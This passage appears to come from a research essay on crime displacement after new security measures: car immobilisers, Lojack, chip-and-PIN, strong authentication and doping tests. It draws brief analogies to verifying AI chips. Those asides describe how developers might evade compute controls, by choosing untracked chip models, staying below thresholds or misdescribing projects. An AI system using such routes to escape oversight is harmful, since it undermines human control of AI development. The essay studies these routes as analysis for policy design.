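By the 1990s thieves had learned to get past steering locks, and manufacturers adopted the electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the key. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Older cars were again exempt, but researchers had better data than they'd had for steering locks.

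van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008. They selected 24 models, each of which got the device as standard in a known year between 1995 and 1998. This allowed them to compare, for example, Volkswagen Golfs from just before the change with Golfs from just after it, while adjusting for the age of the car and for national trends.

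Van Ours and Vollaard found that cars with an engine immobiliser had a theft risk 72% lower than cars without one. Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to the unprotected cars, raising their risk by an estimated 26%. After allowing for this displacement, van Ours and Vollaard put the net reduction at 46%. In the published version, *The engine immobiliser*, the net reduction is 40%.

The lower figure is more believable. The working paper's model uses logarithms, and reading its results directly as percentages exaggerates large falls. If we convert them exactly, the gap between protected and unprotected cars is 51%, the rise for unprotected cars is 30% and the net reduction is 37%. The rise is also uncertain, and its margin of error runs from about zero to double the estimate. Still, it shows how a simple comparison can mislead, because when a thief takes an old car instead of a new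 one, the gap between them widens even though nobody has prevented a theft.

The benefits of immobilisers grew as the stock of unprotected cars shrank each year. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a report for the British Home Office, compared seven nations, counting Scotland separately from England and Wales. Immobilisers took between eight and 14 years to reach half the vehicles on the road. In the five years before that point, the change in thefts ranged from a 33% fall in England and Wales to a 9% rise in Sweden and Australia. In the five years after it, thefts fell by between 34% and 46% in all seven. The United States and Canada reached the halfway point in 2006, six years later than the others. Their sharp falls also came later, which is the best evidence that the immobilisers were responsible.

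Before the halfway point, displacement can cancel the benefit for years. Car thefts in Australia kept rising until 2001, more than ten years after the first immobilisers appeared there. Morgan and colleagues think other pressures on crime outweighed the effect of immobilisers while thieves still had enough unprotected cars to choose from.

Western Australia tried to speed up the adoption of immobilisers. From 1997 it subsidised them for existing cars, but few owners took up the subsidy. In 1999 it banned the sale of any car less than 25 years old that didn't have one. Car thefts began a sustained fall earlier there than in the rest of the country, although the fall may have started in 1995, before either policy. A similar rule for AI would require tracking on any old chip that changed owners, but it would not cover chips that developers already had and intended to keep.

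Protection can spread much faster when it is software. Apple released an activation lock for iPhones in 2013, and nearly 80% of the phones had it within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales, a category that includes many stolen phones, had risen by 7% in the year before the release and fell by 24% in the year after. Morgan and colleagues saw little change in the trends for other types of theft, so there was no obvious displacement.

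### Lojack and thefts in other states

In the European and Australian cases, thieves could find an unprotected car on the same street, but in Mexico the closest substitute was in another state. Lojack, a tracking device that helps police recover stolen cars, came with certain new Ford models in some Mexican states but not others, and the public knew which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the theft risk of these cars fell by 48%, but that 18% of the averted thefts were displaced to the same models in states without Lojack. Of every 100 thefts that would otherwise have happened in the protected states, 48 were averted there and about nine moved elsewhere, for a net reduction of about 39.

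Theft rates for other cars in the protected states hardly changed, so the demand seems to have been for particular models. The thieves needn't have travelled, because dealers in stolen Fords could have bought them from thieves in other states. A researcher who checked only the surrounding streets, or only other cars in the same city, would have concluded there was no displacement. This case is closer to that of AI chips in countries outside an agreement than anything in the reviews of policing.

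The same device had the opposite side effect in the United States, where thieves couldn't tell which cars carried it. Ayres and Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that the arrival of Lojack coincided with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, which benefited owners who had never bought one. They estimated that fewer than 2% of vehicles in a typical market had the device after five years. That may have been enough to reduce theft, because a workshop that breaks up hundreds of stolen cars a month would soon receive one with a tracker. But Lojack can't explain the whole American decline in car theft. Morgan and colleagues point out that in four of the ten states they examined, thefts had peaked before the device arrived.

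In an earlier paper on the Mexican case, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that Lojack harms other owners when thieves can tell which cars have it. If a verifier published a list of the chip models that carried trackers, evaders could, like the Mexican thieves, choose other models. If any chip might carry a tracker, evaders would face the same uncertainty as the American thieves, and even owners of untracked chips might hesitate to evade.

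### The thieves who kept going

Much of the fall in car theft came from casual thieves. In the 2013 Dutch estimates, the immobiliser reduced thefts of the two cheapest classes of car by 68% and 75%. For executive cars, such as the Mercedes E-class, the estimate was only 16%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Van Ours and Vollaard attribute this difference to the type of thief, since joyriders take whatever is easy to steal, while professionals want cars they can sell. British steering locks may have had a similar effect, since the share of stolen cars that were never recovered rose over the years. Webb reads this as a shift towards professional theft, although insurance fraud could also explain part of it.

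Professionals also had the patience to find new methods. For about ten years after immobilisers arrived, almost nobody could defeat one directly. Thieves stole keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms instead, or loaded the car onto a flatbed truck. Eventually some learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. An evaluation that ended after five years would have missed the reprogramming.

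Some of the new methods were worse for victims. Morgan and colleagues report that some of the remaining thieves turned to burgling houses for car keys or robbing drivers. Total thefts still fell a long way, and the researchers tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the decline in England and Wales. But harm probably fell less than the number of thefts.

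## Payment statistics on card fraud after chip cards

Displacement is easier to trace in card fraud than in car theft. A car thief who takes up burglary drops out of the data on car theft, but banks record the amount of each fraudulent payment and whether the thief made it in a shop, at a cash machine or online. If chips drove fraud out of shops, these records should show where it went. They don't show who committed the fraud or how much of it would have happened anyway.

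### Copied stripes go abroad

British banks began their main changeover to "chip and PIN" cards in October 2003. With these cards, the customer types a secret number instead of signing. Losses on face-to-face payments in British shops fell by two thirds, from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to *Card fraud up by a quarter*, a news report on figures from the payments association APACS.

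Total losses on British cards still rose. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK*, a law firm's news item, gives the APACS figures for 2004, and Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* gives most of the APACS figures for 2007. Two trade articles from American Banker, *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud* and *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*, break down counterfeit losses by where thieves used the cards.

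| Losses on British cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards used in Britain | 105.9 | 31.1 | −74.8 |
| Counterfeit cards used abroad | 23.8 | 113.2 | +89.4 |
| Card-not-present fraud | 150.8 | 290.5 | +139.7 |
| All card fraud, including lost and stolen cards | 504 | 535 | +31 |

Copied cards still worked abroad because British banks kept the magnetic stripe on every card so customers could pay in countries without chip terminals. Gangs copied stripes at British petrol stations and cash machines and recorded PINs with small cameras or altered keypads. They sent the data to partners abroad, who made new cards and withdrew cash from machines that couldn't read chips. A consultant told American Banker that over 80% of the money was gone within two to three hours of the first withdrawal.

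Chip and PIN may even have helped these gangs, because customers who used to sign for petrol now entered a PIN, which a thief needs to withdraw cash with a copied card. In 2006 thieves tampered with terminals at some Shell petrol stations to record both magnetic stripe data and PINs, and took more than £1 million.

This is probably the clearest case of displacement in the payment records. Thieves took the same data from the same cards and used it where the new check didn't apply. The extra counterfeit losses abroad exceeded the savings at home, and ordinary growth in foreign card use can't plausibly explain a nearly fivefold rise in three years. But some of the rise might have happened without chips. Fraud at British cash machines rose by 81% in 2004, before chip and PIN was widespread.

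The displacement was also temporary. Counterfeit losses rose another 18% in 2008, to about £170 million, but fell to £47.6 million by 2010, according to King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. That drop accounts for half of the fall in all British card fraud over those two years, from £609.9 million in 2008 (The Global Treasurer, *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, 2009) to £365.4 million in 2010, which the news site PYMNTS called the lowest total since 2000.

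Counterfeit losses fell steeply, partly because thieves had fewer cash machines where counterfeit cards would work. The share of Europe's machines that couldn't read chips fell from nearly half in 2005 to 22% by the end of 2007. British banks also improved the software they used to spot suspicious withdrawals. Losses fell even though the United States, by then the top foreign location for fraud on British cards, had no plans to adopt chips.

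That is somewhat encouraging for an AI agreement that some countries refuse to sign. But a British bank could block a withdrawal in Florida, whereas a verifier has no comparable way to stop an old AI chip from running in a country that won't cooperate.

### Online fraud and online shopping

The larger increase was in card-not-present fraud, and people soon blamed chips for it. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* reported that card-not-present losses rose by 29% in the first half of 2005 from a year earlier, while total card fraud fell by 13%. By 2008 card-not-present losses had reached £328.4 million, more than half of all card fraud, according to the trade magazine Electronic Payments International.

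Card-not-present losses rose 243% between 2001 and 2008, but APACS pointed out that online shopping rose 524% over the same period, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion (its announcement is reproduced in MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*). These figures imply losses of about £96 million in 2001. Losses therefore fell from about £1.45 per £100 of online shopping in 2001 to 80p in 2008. On this measure, growth in online shopping could account for the whole increase in losses.

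The comparison is too favourable, however, because the losses include fraud by phone and mail order, while the sales figures leave out phone and mail orders. If British shoppers spent £7.6 billion by phone and mail in both years, all remote spending grew by 243%, as fast as the losses, and the fraud rate stayed the same. If they spent more than that, the rate rose.

The period is also a problem because it begins well before chip and PIN. A better test is whether losses grew faster once the new cards arrived. Card-not-present losses rose by 24% in 2004, about 21% in 2005, 16% in 2006, 37% in 2007 and 13% in 2008. If they had kept growing at the 2004 rate, they would have reached about £357 million in 2008, more than the actual total.

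Growth in remote-payment losses stands out only in 2007, the first full year after banks made PINs compulsory wherever both the card and the terminal supported them. If these losses had risen by 16% again that year, they would have been about £45 million lower. That difference equals 30% of the fall in shop losses since 2004 and is a reasonable rough estimate of how much fraud moved from shops to remote payments. The true share could be higher if thieves moved gradually, because what looks like ordinary growth in earlier years would then include some displaced fraud.

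Loss figures also don't show whether online fraud comes from people who previously committed fraud in shops or from newcomers who would have started online with or without chips. Finch (2011), in *Strategies of Adaptation and Diversification*, interviewed fraudsters in 2004, while chip and PIN was still spreading, and again in 2009, to learn how far they had developed new methods. By 2009, fraud with stolen cards had fallen and fraud that doesn't require a PIN had risen. Finch suggests that fraudsters may have adapted to get around the new system.

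An interviewer can ask a fraudster what he used to do, what he tried next and why he rejected the alternatives. The answers would help fill in the payoff model's costs and risks, which loss statistics leave out. Interviews are less useful for estimating how much fraud moved. By 2009, fraudsters who had quit were probably harder to find than those still active, so interviews could easily overstate how many adapted.

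### France and Australia

In France, shops became harder targets for card fraud about two decades before online payments did. All French banks were issuing chip cards by 1994, when hardly anyone shopped online. King found that the French card fraud rate rose steadily from 2010 to 2015, closely following card-not-present losses. The switch to chip cards probably does not explain this rise, because French banks had completed it 16 years before the rise began.

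French banks and merchants then adopted 3-D Secure, a system in which the buyer confirms an online purchase with the bank, for example by entering a one-time code. By 2017 it covered 41% of card-not-present payments. The rate of card-not-present fraud fell from 36.4 basis points in 2015 (€36.40 of every €10,000 spent) to 26 in 2017 (€26). The rate for domestic payments that went through 3-D Secure was only 6 basis points.

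Australian banks began moving to chips in 2008, and in 2013 and 2014 the card networks changed their rules so that a shop or bank that hadn't adopted chips had to pay for counterfeit fraud. Card-not-present losses rose sharply in 2014, which fits the familiar pattern of displacement. But counterfeit losses also rose after the rule change, because the owners of cash machines had until the end of 2016 to convert them. Thieves could keep using copied cards at the machines for two or three years after the deadlines for shops.

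In 2017, with the cash machines converted, counterfeit losses fell to their lowest level since the changeover began. Card-not-present losses grew by about 13% that year, their slowest rate over the same period, when they should have grown faster if many thieves had moved online. Some displacement may still have occurred, because Australian firms were also adopting better online checks around this time, and without displacement those checks might have slowed the growth further.

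### The American exception

The United States switched to chip cards even later. In October 2015 the card networks introduced a rule like Australia's for most shops. The share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments that used a chip rose from less than 5% that year to nearly 90% in 2022. If the folklore were right, online fraud should have surged.

Hayashi tested this with debit card data in a briefing for the Kansas City Fed, part of the American central bank. American debit payments run on two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally verified in-person customers by signature, while smaller networks such as STAR and NYCE, which grew out of cash machine networks, did so by PIN.

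On the signature networks, the rate of card-not-present fraud rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015. It rose by less than 2 basis points between 2015 and 2017 and by slightly more than 2 between 2017 and 2019, so it grew faster just before the changeover than just after. On the PIN networks, the rate rose from 2.1 basis points in 2013 to 8.5 in 2015, rose by less than 3 more by 2017, and then fell.

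Hayashi suggests two possible reasons. One is that in-person fraud stayed profitable. A thief could copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a terminal that failed to read the chip might accept the stripe instead. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to convert. Thieves could also use lost or stolen cards fairly easily, because the signature networks didn't require a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring signatures too. Hayashi's companion briefing on in-person fraud, also for the Kansas City Fed, gives these rates for debit cards:

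| In-person debit fraud (basis points) | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen, PIN networks | 1.1 | 1.6 |

In France and Australia, the rate of counterfeit card fraud was about 0.1 basis points in 2021, and the rate for lost or stolen cards was below 1 basis point. American banks had introduced chips without making in-person fraud nearly as difficult as it was in those two countries, and many thieves therefore had no reason to give it up.

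Hayashi's other explanation is that online fraud was already harder to commit in the United States. Countries that introduced chips in the early 2000s had little online shopping to protect. By 2015 American merchants and banks had a great deal of it, and they had already adopted several tools to detect online fraud. The American card-not-present fraud rate was lower than the French and Australian rates until very recently.

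These explanations have different implications for AI. If in-person fraud stayed easy, the American case is a weak test of displacement. If better online checks deterred thieves from moving online, the case suggests that a verifier should harden the likely substitute channels before the main one.

Data from the PIN networks partly support the second explanation. Total in-person fraud on them fell from 6.5 basis points in 2017 to 3.7 in 2021, and their remote fraud rate also fell between 2017 and 2019. But these networks handled only a small fraction of online debit spending, and a thief who gave up on PIN purchases could have turned to online payments on Visa or Mastercard, so the data don't settle the question.

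Federal Reserve figures for all cards look more like the British pattern. According to King, the remote fraud rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points between 2015 and 2016, while the in-person rate fell from 12.2 to 9.3. These figures include credit and prepaid cards, which Hayashi's exclude. Since the remote rate rose much less on debit cards, it probably rose more than average on credit cards.

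The two sets of figures also cover different periods. Counterfeit fraud on the signature debit networks fell at first too, from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back up to 9.1 by 2021. The all-card figures stop in 2016, so they could show only the early part of the fall and not the later rise.

The all-card figures allow a rough estimate of how much fraud might have moved in that first year. King puts American card fraud at $7.5 billion in 2016, of which nearly $4.6 billion was remote. Given the fraud rates, this implies about $2.5 trillion of remote spending and $3.1 trillion of in-person spending. At those spending levels, the fall in the in-person rate reduced fraud by about $900 million, while the rise in the remote rate added about $790 million.

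If the remote rate would otherwise have stayed at its 2015 level, displacement cancelled almost nine tenths of the gain. But remote fraud on the signature debit networks had been rising by about 1.3 basis points a year before the changeover. If all cards had the same trend, displacement cancelled only about half of the gain. Both estimates rest on a single year's change, so I don't put much weight on either.

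More recent data suggest that online debit fraud has continued to rise. The debit network Pulse surveyed card issuers and found that the average card-not-present fraud rate rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023. However, this average weights small and large banks equally. It also doesn't show whether thieves eventually moved from in-store to online fraud or online fraud grew for other reasons.

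### Strong checks on online payments

European regulators then hardened online payments by requiring *strong customer authentication*, which payment firms had to implement across the market by the end of 2020. Under this requirement, a customer must usually confirm an electronic payment in two independent ways, such as a password and a code from a phone. For remote payments, the confirmation code works only for the stated amount and recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it for a different purchase.

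The European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that card-not-present losses on cards from the Single Euro Payments Area (the EU and some neighbouring countries) fell by 12% to €1.28 billion in 2021, even though total card spending rose by 12%. The fall was concentrated in payments to merchants whose banks were inside the area, where the new rules applied.

Europeans' card payments outside the area grew by more than 21%, while fraud on them rose by 6% in value, so the fraud rate there fell too. There is no clear sign that thieves moved abroad on a large scale that year. However, the pandemic disrupted travel and shopping in both 2020 and 2021, so it is difficult to know what would have happened without the rules.

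Location seems to have a much stronger effect in a later comparison. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that the fraud rate for card payments in 2024 was 17 times higher when the recipient's payment provider was outside the European Economic Area (EEA) than when the payment was domestic. Providers outside the EEA don't have to apply strong authentication and often don't.

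The absence of strong authentication can't explain the whole gap, because cross-border payments are riskier for other reasons too. The fraud rate for all cross-border card payments, including those inside the EEA, was more than seven times the domestic rate. The regulators suggest that this is partly due to poor cooperation between payment firms in different countries.

A closer comparison is between payments with and without strong authentication in the same region. Within the EEA, card payments without it had about twice the fraud rate of those with it, and outside the EEA they had about three times the rate. These ratios don't isolate the effect of strong authentication either, because firms can exempt payments they consider low-risk. None of these comparisons measures displacement, which would require knowing how the rules changed fraud rates abroad.

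Exemptions from strong authentication are another possible route for evasion. European firms can skip it for small payments, for online purchases that their software rates as low-risk, and for several other categories. In 2024, most categories of remote card payments that skipped it had a higher fraud rate than the average for all card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may choose payments likely to qualify for an exemption. But remote card payments have always been riskier than payments in shops, so the high rates alone don't prove this.

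Firms also classified about a quarter of the remote card payments without strong authentication as outside the scope of the rules, though the regulators doubt that all of them were. Under an AI agreement with compute thresholds, developers could likewise stay just below a threshold or misdescribe a project that was above it.

### Persuading the customer to pay

A fraudster can also avoid authentication by getting the account holder to make the payment. In an authorised transfer scam, the victim believes he is paying for a real product, investment or bill and passes every check himself. In the EEA, total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's announcement of the joint report (EBA, 2025). Fraudulent bank transfers rose 24% to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose only 4%. Manipulation of the payer caused 74% of the transfer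 losses in 2024, up from 65% the year before.

In Britain these scams now cost almost as much as all card fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the main British banking association, puts their cost at £576.4 million in 2025. Card-not-present fraud cost £423.5 million and counterfeit cards only £4.7 million.

The records can't confirm that authorised scams are the last stage of a long shift in fraud from shops to websites to the customers themselves. UK Finance first collected data on these scams for 2017 and has comparable figures only from 2020, long after chips arrived. Losses also didn't rise steadily after strong authentication was introduced. They fell from £583.2 million in 2021 to £459.7 million in 2023 and then rose again.

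Authorised scams fall into two groups. In one, the victim intends to pay a real person or company, but a criminal redirects the money, for example by emailing false bank details for a house purchase. In the other, the payee is the fraudster, who may advertise a phone that doesn't exist or run a fake investment fund. Two thirds of British authorised scams begin online.

Banks have better tools against redirection than against fraudulent payees. One of them, confirmation of payee, checks whether the name the customer enters matches the account, so money meant for a solicitor is less likely to reach a stranger's account unnoticed. It can't help when the victim wrongly trusts the person he means to pay. Redirection fell from more than half of authorised scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, when it cost about £139 million. Losses to fraudulent payees reached £437 million that year.

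Fraudsters may well have moved from redirection scams to fraudulent-payee scams, but this probably explains only part of the change. Since 2020, losses to fraudulent payees have risen roughly three times as much as losses to redirection have fallen. Unless the fraudsters who switched became much more successful, most of the increase has another cause. The rise in 2025 also includes scams from earlier years, because victims may take years to realise that an investment or a romance was fake.

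### What the criminals gained from moving

Even when fraudsters get past a stronger check, they may get less money each time. One-time passcodes didn't stop British card-not-present fraud, because criminals learned to trick customers into revealing them. But UK Finance credits such checks with reducing the average loss:

| British card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Card-not-present cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
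| Card-not-present losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Average card-not-present loss per case | £300 | £132 |
| All card fraud per £10,000 spent | £8.40 | £5.70 |

Cases of card fraud have more than doubled since 2016, but the total stolen has fallen slightly, so either figure alone would give a misleading picture. Criminals now take less than half as much per card on average, and inflation has further reduced the value of what they take. Banks refund customers nearly all of the money, but more customers now have to report fraud and replace their cards.

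Thieves can make up for smaller thefts by committing more of them. A hundred small AI models, however, aren't equivalent to one large model, so a developer who splits his chips between many sites also needs distributed training to make them work together. This makes moving to smaller clusters less attractive than moving to smaller thefts, unless the engineering turns out to be easy.

The ratio of card fraud to card spending is the best single measure of the net effect on card fraud, because it includes fraud in shops, abroad and online. The British ratio fell from 14.1 basis points in 2004 to 9.5 in 2006, according to Professional Security, a trade magazine. It then rose to about 12 in 2008, when counterfeiting abroad was near its height. This was still lower than before the changeover, so displacement had offset only part of the gain.

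The ratio was 7.4 by 2010 and 5.7 in 2025. The exact years in the later series are uncertain because King gives 7.0 for 2017, whereas UK Finance now lists 7.0 under 2018 and 8.3 under 2017. This uncertainty hardly affects the long-term trend.

The ratio doesn't include authorised transfer scams, so fraudsters could have lowered it by moving to them. But even if every such scam in 2025 replaced a card fraud, fraud would still have fallen relative to card spending. Adding the scams' £576.4 million to card losses gives a total of about 11 basis points of card spending, compared with 14.1 for card fraud alone in 2004. Chips don't account for all of the fall, since banks also introduced better fraud-detection software and online checks over the same period.

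An authorised scam is usually worse for the victim than a card fraud of the same size. In the EEA, users of payment services bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% of those from card fraud. In Britain, the average investment scam cost nearly £14,900 in 2025, and victims got back only 48% of their losses.

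## Test results and case records on doping after new tests

Sports authorities rely mainly on laboratory tests to find doping because almost nobody complains about it, whereas banks learn about most card fraud from customers who notice missing money. A test detects only what chemists designed it to detect. If a laboratory introduces a test for one steroid and positives later fall from 50 a year to five, the count alone can't show whether athletes stopped doping or switched drugs.

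Positive tests also greatly understate how common doping is. Only 1 to 2% of tests in laboratories accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) give a suspicious result, according to Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field*. Laboratories design tests to avoid accusing innocent athletes, so the tests miss many guilty ones. The number of positives can rise when doping hasn't increased. In 2004 WADA tightened its limit for one sign of testosterone use, and Catlin, Fitch and Ljungqvist (2008), in *Medicine and science in the fight against doping in sport*, call this a major reason more samples tested positive for steroids in the following years.

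Researchers therefore use other evidence, all of it imperfect:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retests of stored samples | Drugs that the original test missed | Some methods leave no trace in the sample |
| Blood values across a whole group | Roughly how common blood doping is | Depends on assumptions about normal blood |
| Confessions and investigations | Methods and motives | Witnesses may lie, and careful cheats stay silent |
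| Anonymous surveys | Doping of every kind | Athletes may lie or misunderstand the question |
| Performance trends | Whether doping still improves results | Training, equipment and prize money change too |

Blood values can show how common doping is in a group even when they can't identify any individual who doped. In an example from Sottas and colleagues, about four of 200 undoped male endurance athletes should have more than 164 grams of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per litre of blood. If 30 athletes in a tested group of 200 exceed that level, roughly 21 to 29 of them have unnaturally high values. Illness could explain a few, but the relevant diseases are rare, so doping must account for most.

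### Testosterone before there was a test

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) first tested for anabolic steroids at the 1976 Games in Montreal, where eight athletes failed. The tests could detect synthetic steroids but not doses of testosterone, which the body also makes. *The Lessons of Crisis* (Hunt, 2008) describes how East German scientists switched their athletes from synthetic steroids to testosterone before competitions.

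At the 1980 Moscow Games, laboratories ran more than 9,600 analyses and reported no positives. Manfred Donike, a West German member of the IOC's medical commission, then privately retested some of the urine. He compared the amount of testosterone with that of epitestosterone, a related compound. Urine normally contains about equal amounts of the two, but taking testosterone raises only the amount of testosterone. The ratio was above six to one in a fifth of the samples he tested, including those of 16 gold medallists.

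In 1982 Donike called the increase in testosterone use "a direct consequence of the doping control for anabolic steroids". His retests are better evidence that testosterone use had increased than that steroid testing caused the increase. Some people have naturally high ratios, but surely not one in five. However, athletes had been taking testosterone since the 1960s, and nobody had measured the ratio in earlier Olympic samples, so it is unclear how much of this use began because of the steroid tests.

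Sample tampering may also explain the lack of positives in Moscow. Play the Game (2018), a sports-ethics website, reports a former KGB officer's account that a colleague posed as a doping inspector and replaced positive samples with clean urine. If that is true, some athletes may still have been using steroids that the laboratory could detect. But tampering can't explain the evidence of testosterone use, because clean urine wouldn't have produced the high ratios that Donike found.

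According to *Geneticizing Ethnicity and Diet*, the IOC adopted Donike's test in 1982 and used it on all 1,510 samples at the Los Angeles Games two years later. Testosterone had gone untested for six to eight years after Montreal. Only five of the Los Angeles samples exceeded the limit. This is weak evidence of deterrence because the Soviet Union and East Germany boycotted those Games, and because American officials had tested their own athletes beforehand, which warned those who were doping. Hunt reports that 86 American athletes failed these earlier tests.

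Better tests made some athletes withdraw from competition, at least when they had no time to adapt. At the 1983 Pan-American Games in Caracas, 12 members of the American track and field team left before their events to avoid the tests.

The East Germans probably lost little by switching to testosterone. Inspectors tested only at competitions, so athletes could keep using synthetic steroids in training and needed to replace them with testosterone only when they might have to give a sample.

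### THG and the syringe

Tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) was difficult to find because nobody outside a small circle knew it existed, so laboratories weren't looking for it. It also broke down inside the heated instrument that laboratories then used for most steroid tests. Catlin and colleagues write that its makers designed it solely to beat the test. BALCO, an American company that presented itself as a supplier of food supplements to athletes, distributed it.

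Laboratories discovered THG with the help of an anonymous coach, who posted a used syringe to the US Anti-Doping Agency in 2003. Eight researchers identified the contents within two months. It is harder to say how long athletes had been using the drug, because tests that couldn't detect it left no record of when its use began.

WADA's laboratories then changed their screening method, and by 2008 they had not found THG again. Its users may have quit or moved to another unknown drug. The new method was also better at finding several older steroids, and it produced what Catlin and colleagues call "epidemics of positive cases" for some of them. Many athletes, then, had not switched to secret drugs.

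Designer steroids are difficult and risky substitutes to supply because they require a skilled chemist and a discreet distributor, and any customer could become an informer. The number of possible drugs is less of a constraint, since *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* notes that chemists could make an almost unlimited number of variants.

Laboratories can detect unfamiliar steroids by looking for their effects. The athlete who had taken norbolethone in 2002 first aroused suspicion because their natural steroid levels were unusually low, which happens when the body responds to an outside supply. Researchers have also built a test from yeast cells that react to any substance that acts like testosterone, whatever its structure. A verifier of AI chips could similarly look for heat and power use, which don't depend on the chip model.

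### The return of blood transfusion

Endurance athletes dope mainly to get more red cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles, into their blood. In the 1970s some did this with transfusions. By the end of the 1980s they had an easier option, a manufactured form of erythropoietin (EPO), the hormone that makes the body produce red cells. *Gel card kit to detect recent homologous blood transfusion for anti-doping purpose* describes how transfusion then seemed to decline. Athletes did not make this first switch because of a test, so it was not displacement.

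Cycling's governing body, the UCI, couldn't detect EPO in the 1990s, so from 1997 it measured the drug's effect and barred men from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Saugy and Leuenberger (2020), in *Antidoping*, write that EPO could raise a rider from a natural 44% to 55% or 60%. The limit cut the largest possible increase for such a rider from 16 percentage points to six, but teams now also knew how much they could raise a rider's level without exceeding it. By 1998 the major teams had bought blood analysers to check that their readings agreed with the UCI's.

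A urine test for EPO followed in 2000, and the UCI began using it in 2001. Inspectors chose whom to test partly by counting reticulocytes, which are young red cells. EPO raises their number. When the blood already has more red cells than it needs, for instance after a transfusion, the body makes fewer new ones and the number falls. Zorzoli, in *Blood Monitoring in Anti-Doping Setting*, gives the UCI's results for cyclists:

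| Blood samples from cyclists | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples analysed | 1,541 | 2,351 | 2,073 | 2,029 |
| Unusually many young red cells | 3.4% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Unusually few young red cells | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The third row suggests that doping had changed form, although the second row alone would give the impression that it had nearly disappeared. Average haemoglobin, which had been falling since 1997, also began to rise again in 2003.

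Zorzoli notes that the UCI had not changed its equipment, its procedures or the group of riders it tested, and that altitude training can't produce such low counts. But a low count can follow a course of EPO as well as a transfusion, and Zorzoli thinks some riders had changed how they used EPO instead of giving it up. The table is therefore good evidence that riders responded to the tests, but it can't show how much of that response was transfusion.

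The history of transfusion makes displacement more plausible. Athletes had abandoned transfusion for EPO, which was more convenient, so they had little reason to return to it unless EPO had become riskier. *Gel card kit* describes transfusion of an athlete's own blood as relatively complex and costly, since someone must draw, refrigerate and return the blood.

A test for transfusions from another person arrived in August 2004, about three years after the UCI started testing for EPO. It works by finding two populations of red cells in one body, so it can't detect transfusions of an athlete's own blood. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) reports that there was still no valid direct test for these. The best available check is the biological passport.

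Some athletes tried replacing EPO with darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative that had gone on sale in the United States four months before the 2002 Winter Olympics. The existing EPO test could also detect darbepoetin, and laboratories found it in three athletes who had won eight medals at those Games.

### What cyclists gained after the passport

In the *2015 CIRC-Report*, the Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which investigated cycling's history of doping, worried most about doses of EPO too small for the passport to flag. The commission heard that either fewer elite riders were doping or those who did gained less from it.

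According to the cycling news site road.cc, the report put the performance gain from doping at 3 to 5%, compared with 10 to 15% at the height of EPO use. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the benefit per rider fell by about two thirds, which would be a large net effect even if no rider had stopped doping.

These figures are estimates, and the earlier one may be too high. *Athlete Atypicity on the Edge of Human Achievement* cites studies in which EPO increased maximum oxygen uptake by 6 to 7%. Oxygen uptake isn't the same as speed, but a 10 to 15% gain in performance would be surprising if EPO were the only cause. If the original gain was smaller, the passport had less effect.

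### How common blood doping remained in athletics

Athletics has better data than cycling on how many competitors dope. Sottas and colleagues analysed 7,289 blood samples from 2,737 elite track and field athletes between 2001 and 2009. They estimated that 14% of the samples showed blood doping, with 18% in endurance events and 3% in the others. The estimates differed much more between countries, with 48% for men from one unnamed country and 1% for women from another.

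These are percentages of samples, and officials took more samples from athletes who already looked suspicious. The percentage of athletes who doped was therefore probably lower.

Faiss and colleagues avoided this problem by using samples from everyone at the World Championships in 2011 and 2013. Athletics adopted the passport in 2011, so they expected doping to fall between the two championships. Their estimate of the share of endurance athletes who were doping went from 18% to 15%, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate fell from 22% to 12% among women and rose from 15% to 17% among men, but neither change was statistically significant.

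The estimates for some countries changed far more than the overall figure. In one country the estimate fell from 74% to 9%, in another it fell from 89% to 25%, and in a third it rose from zero to 27%. Each of these estimates is based on fewer than 35 athletes per championship. The Moscow laboratory, which later lost its accreditation in the Russian doping scandal, also handled the 2013 samples, and Faiss and colleagues had to correct for a general shift in its readings.

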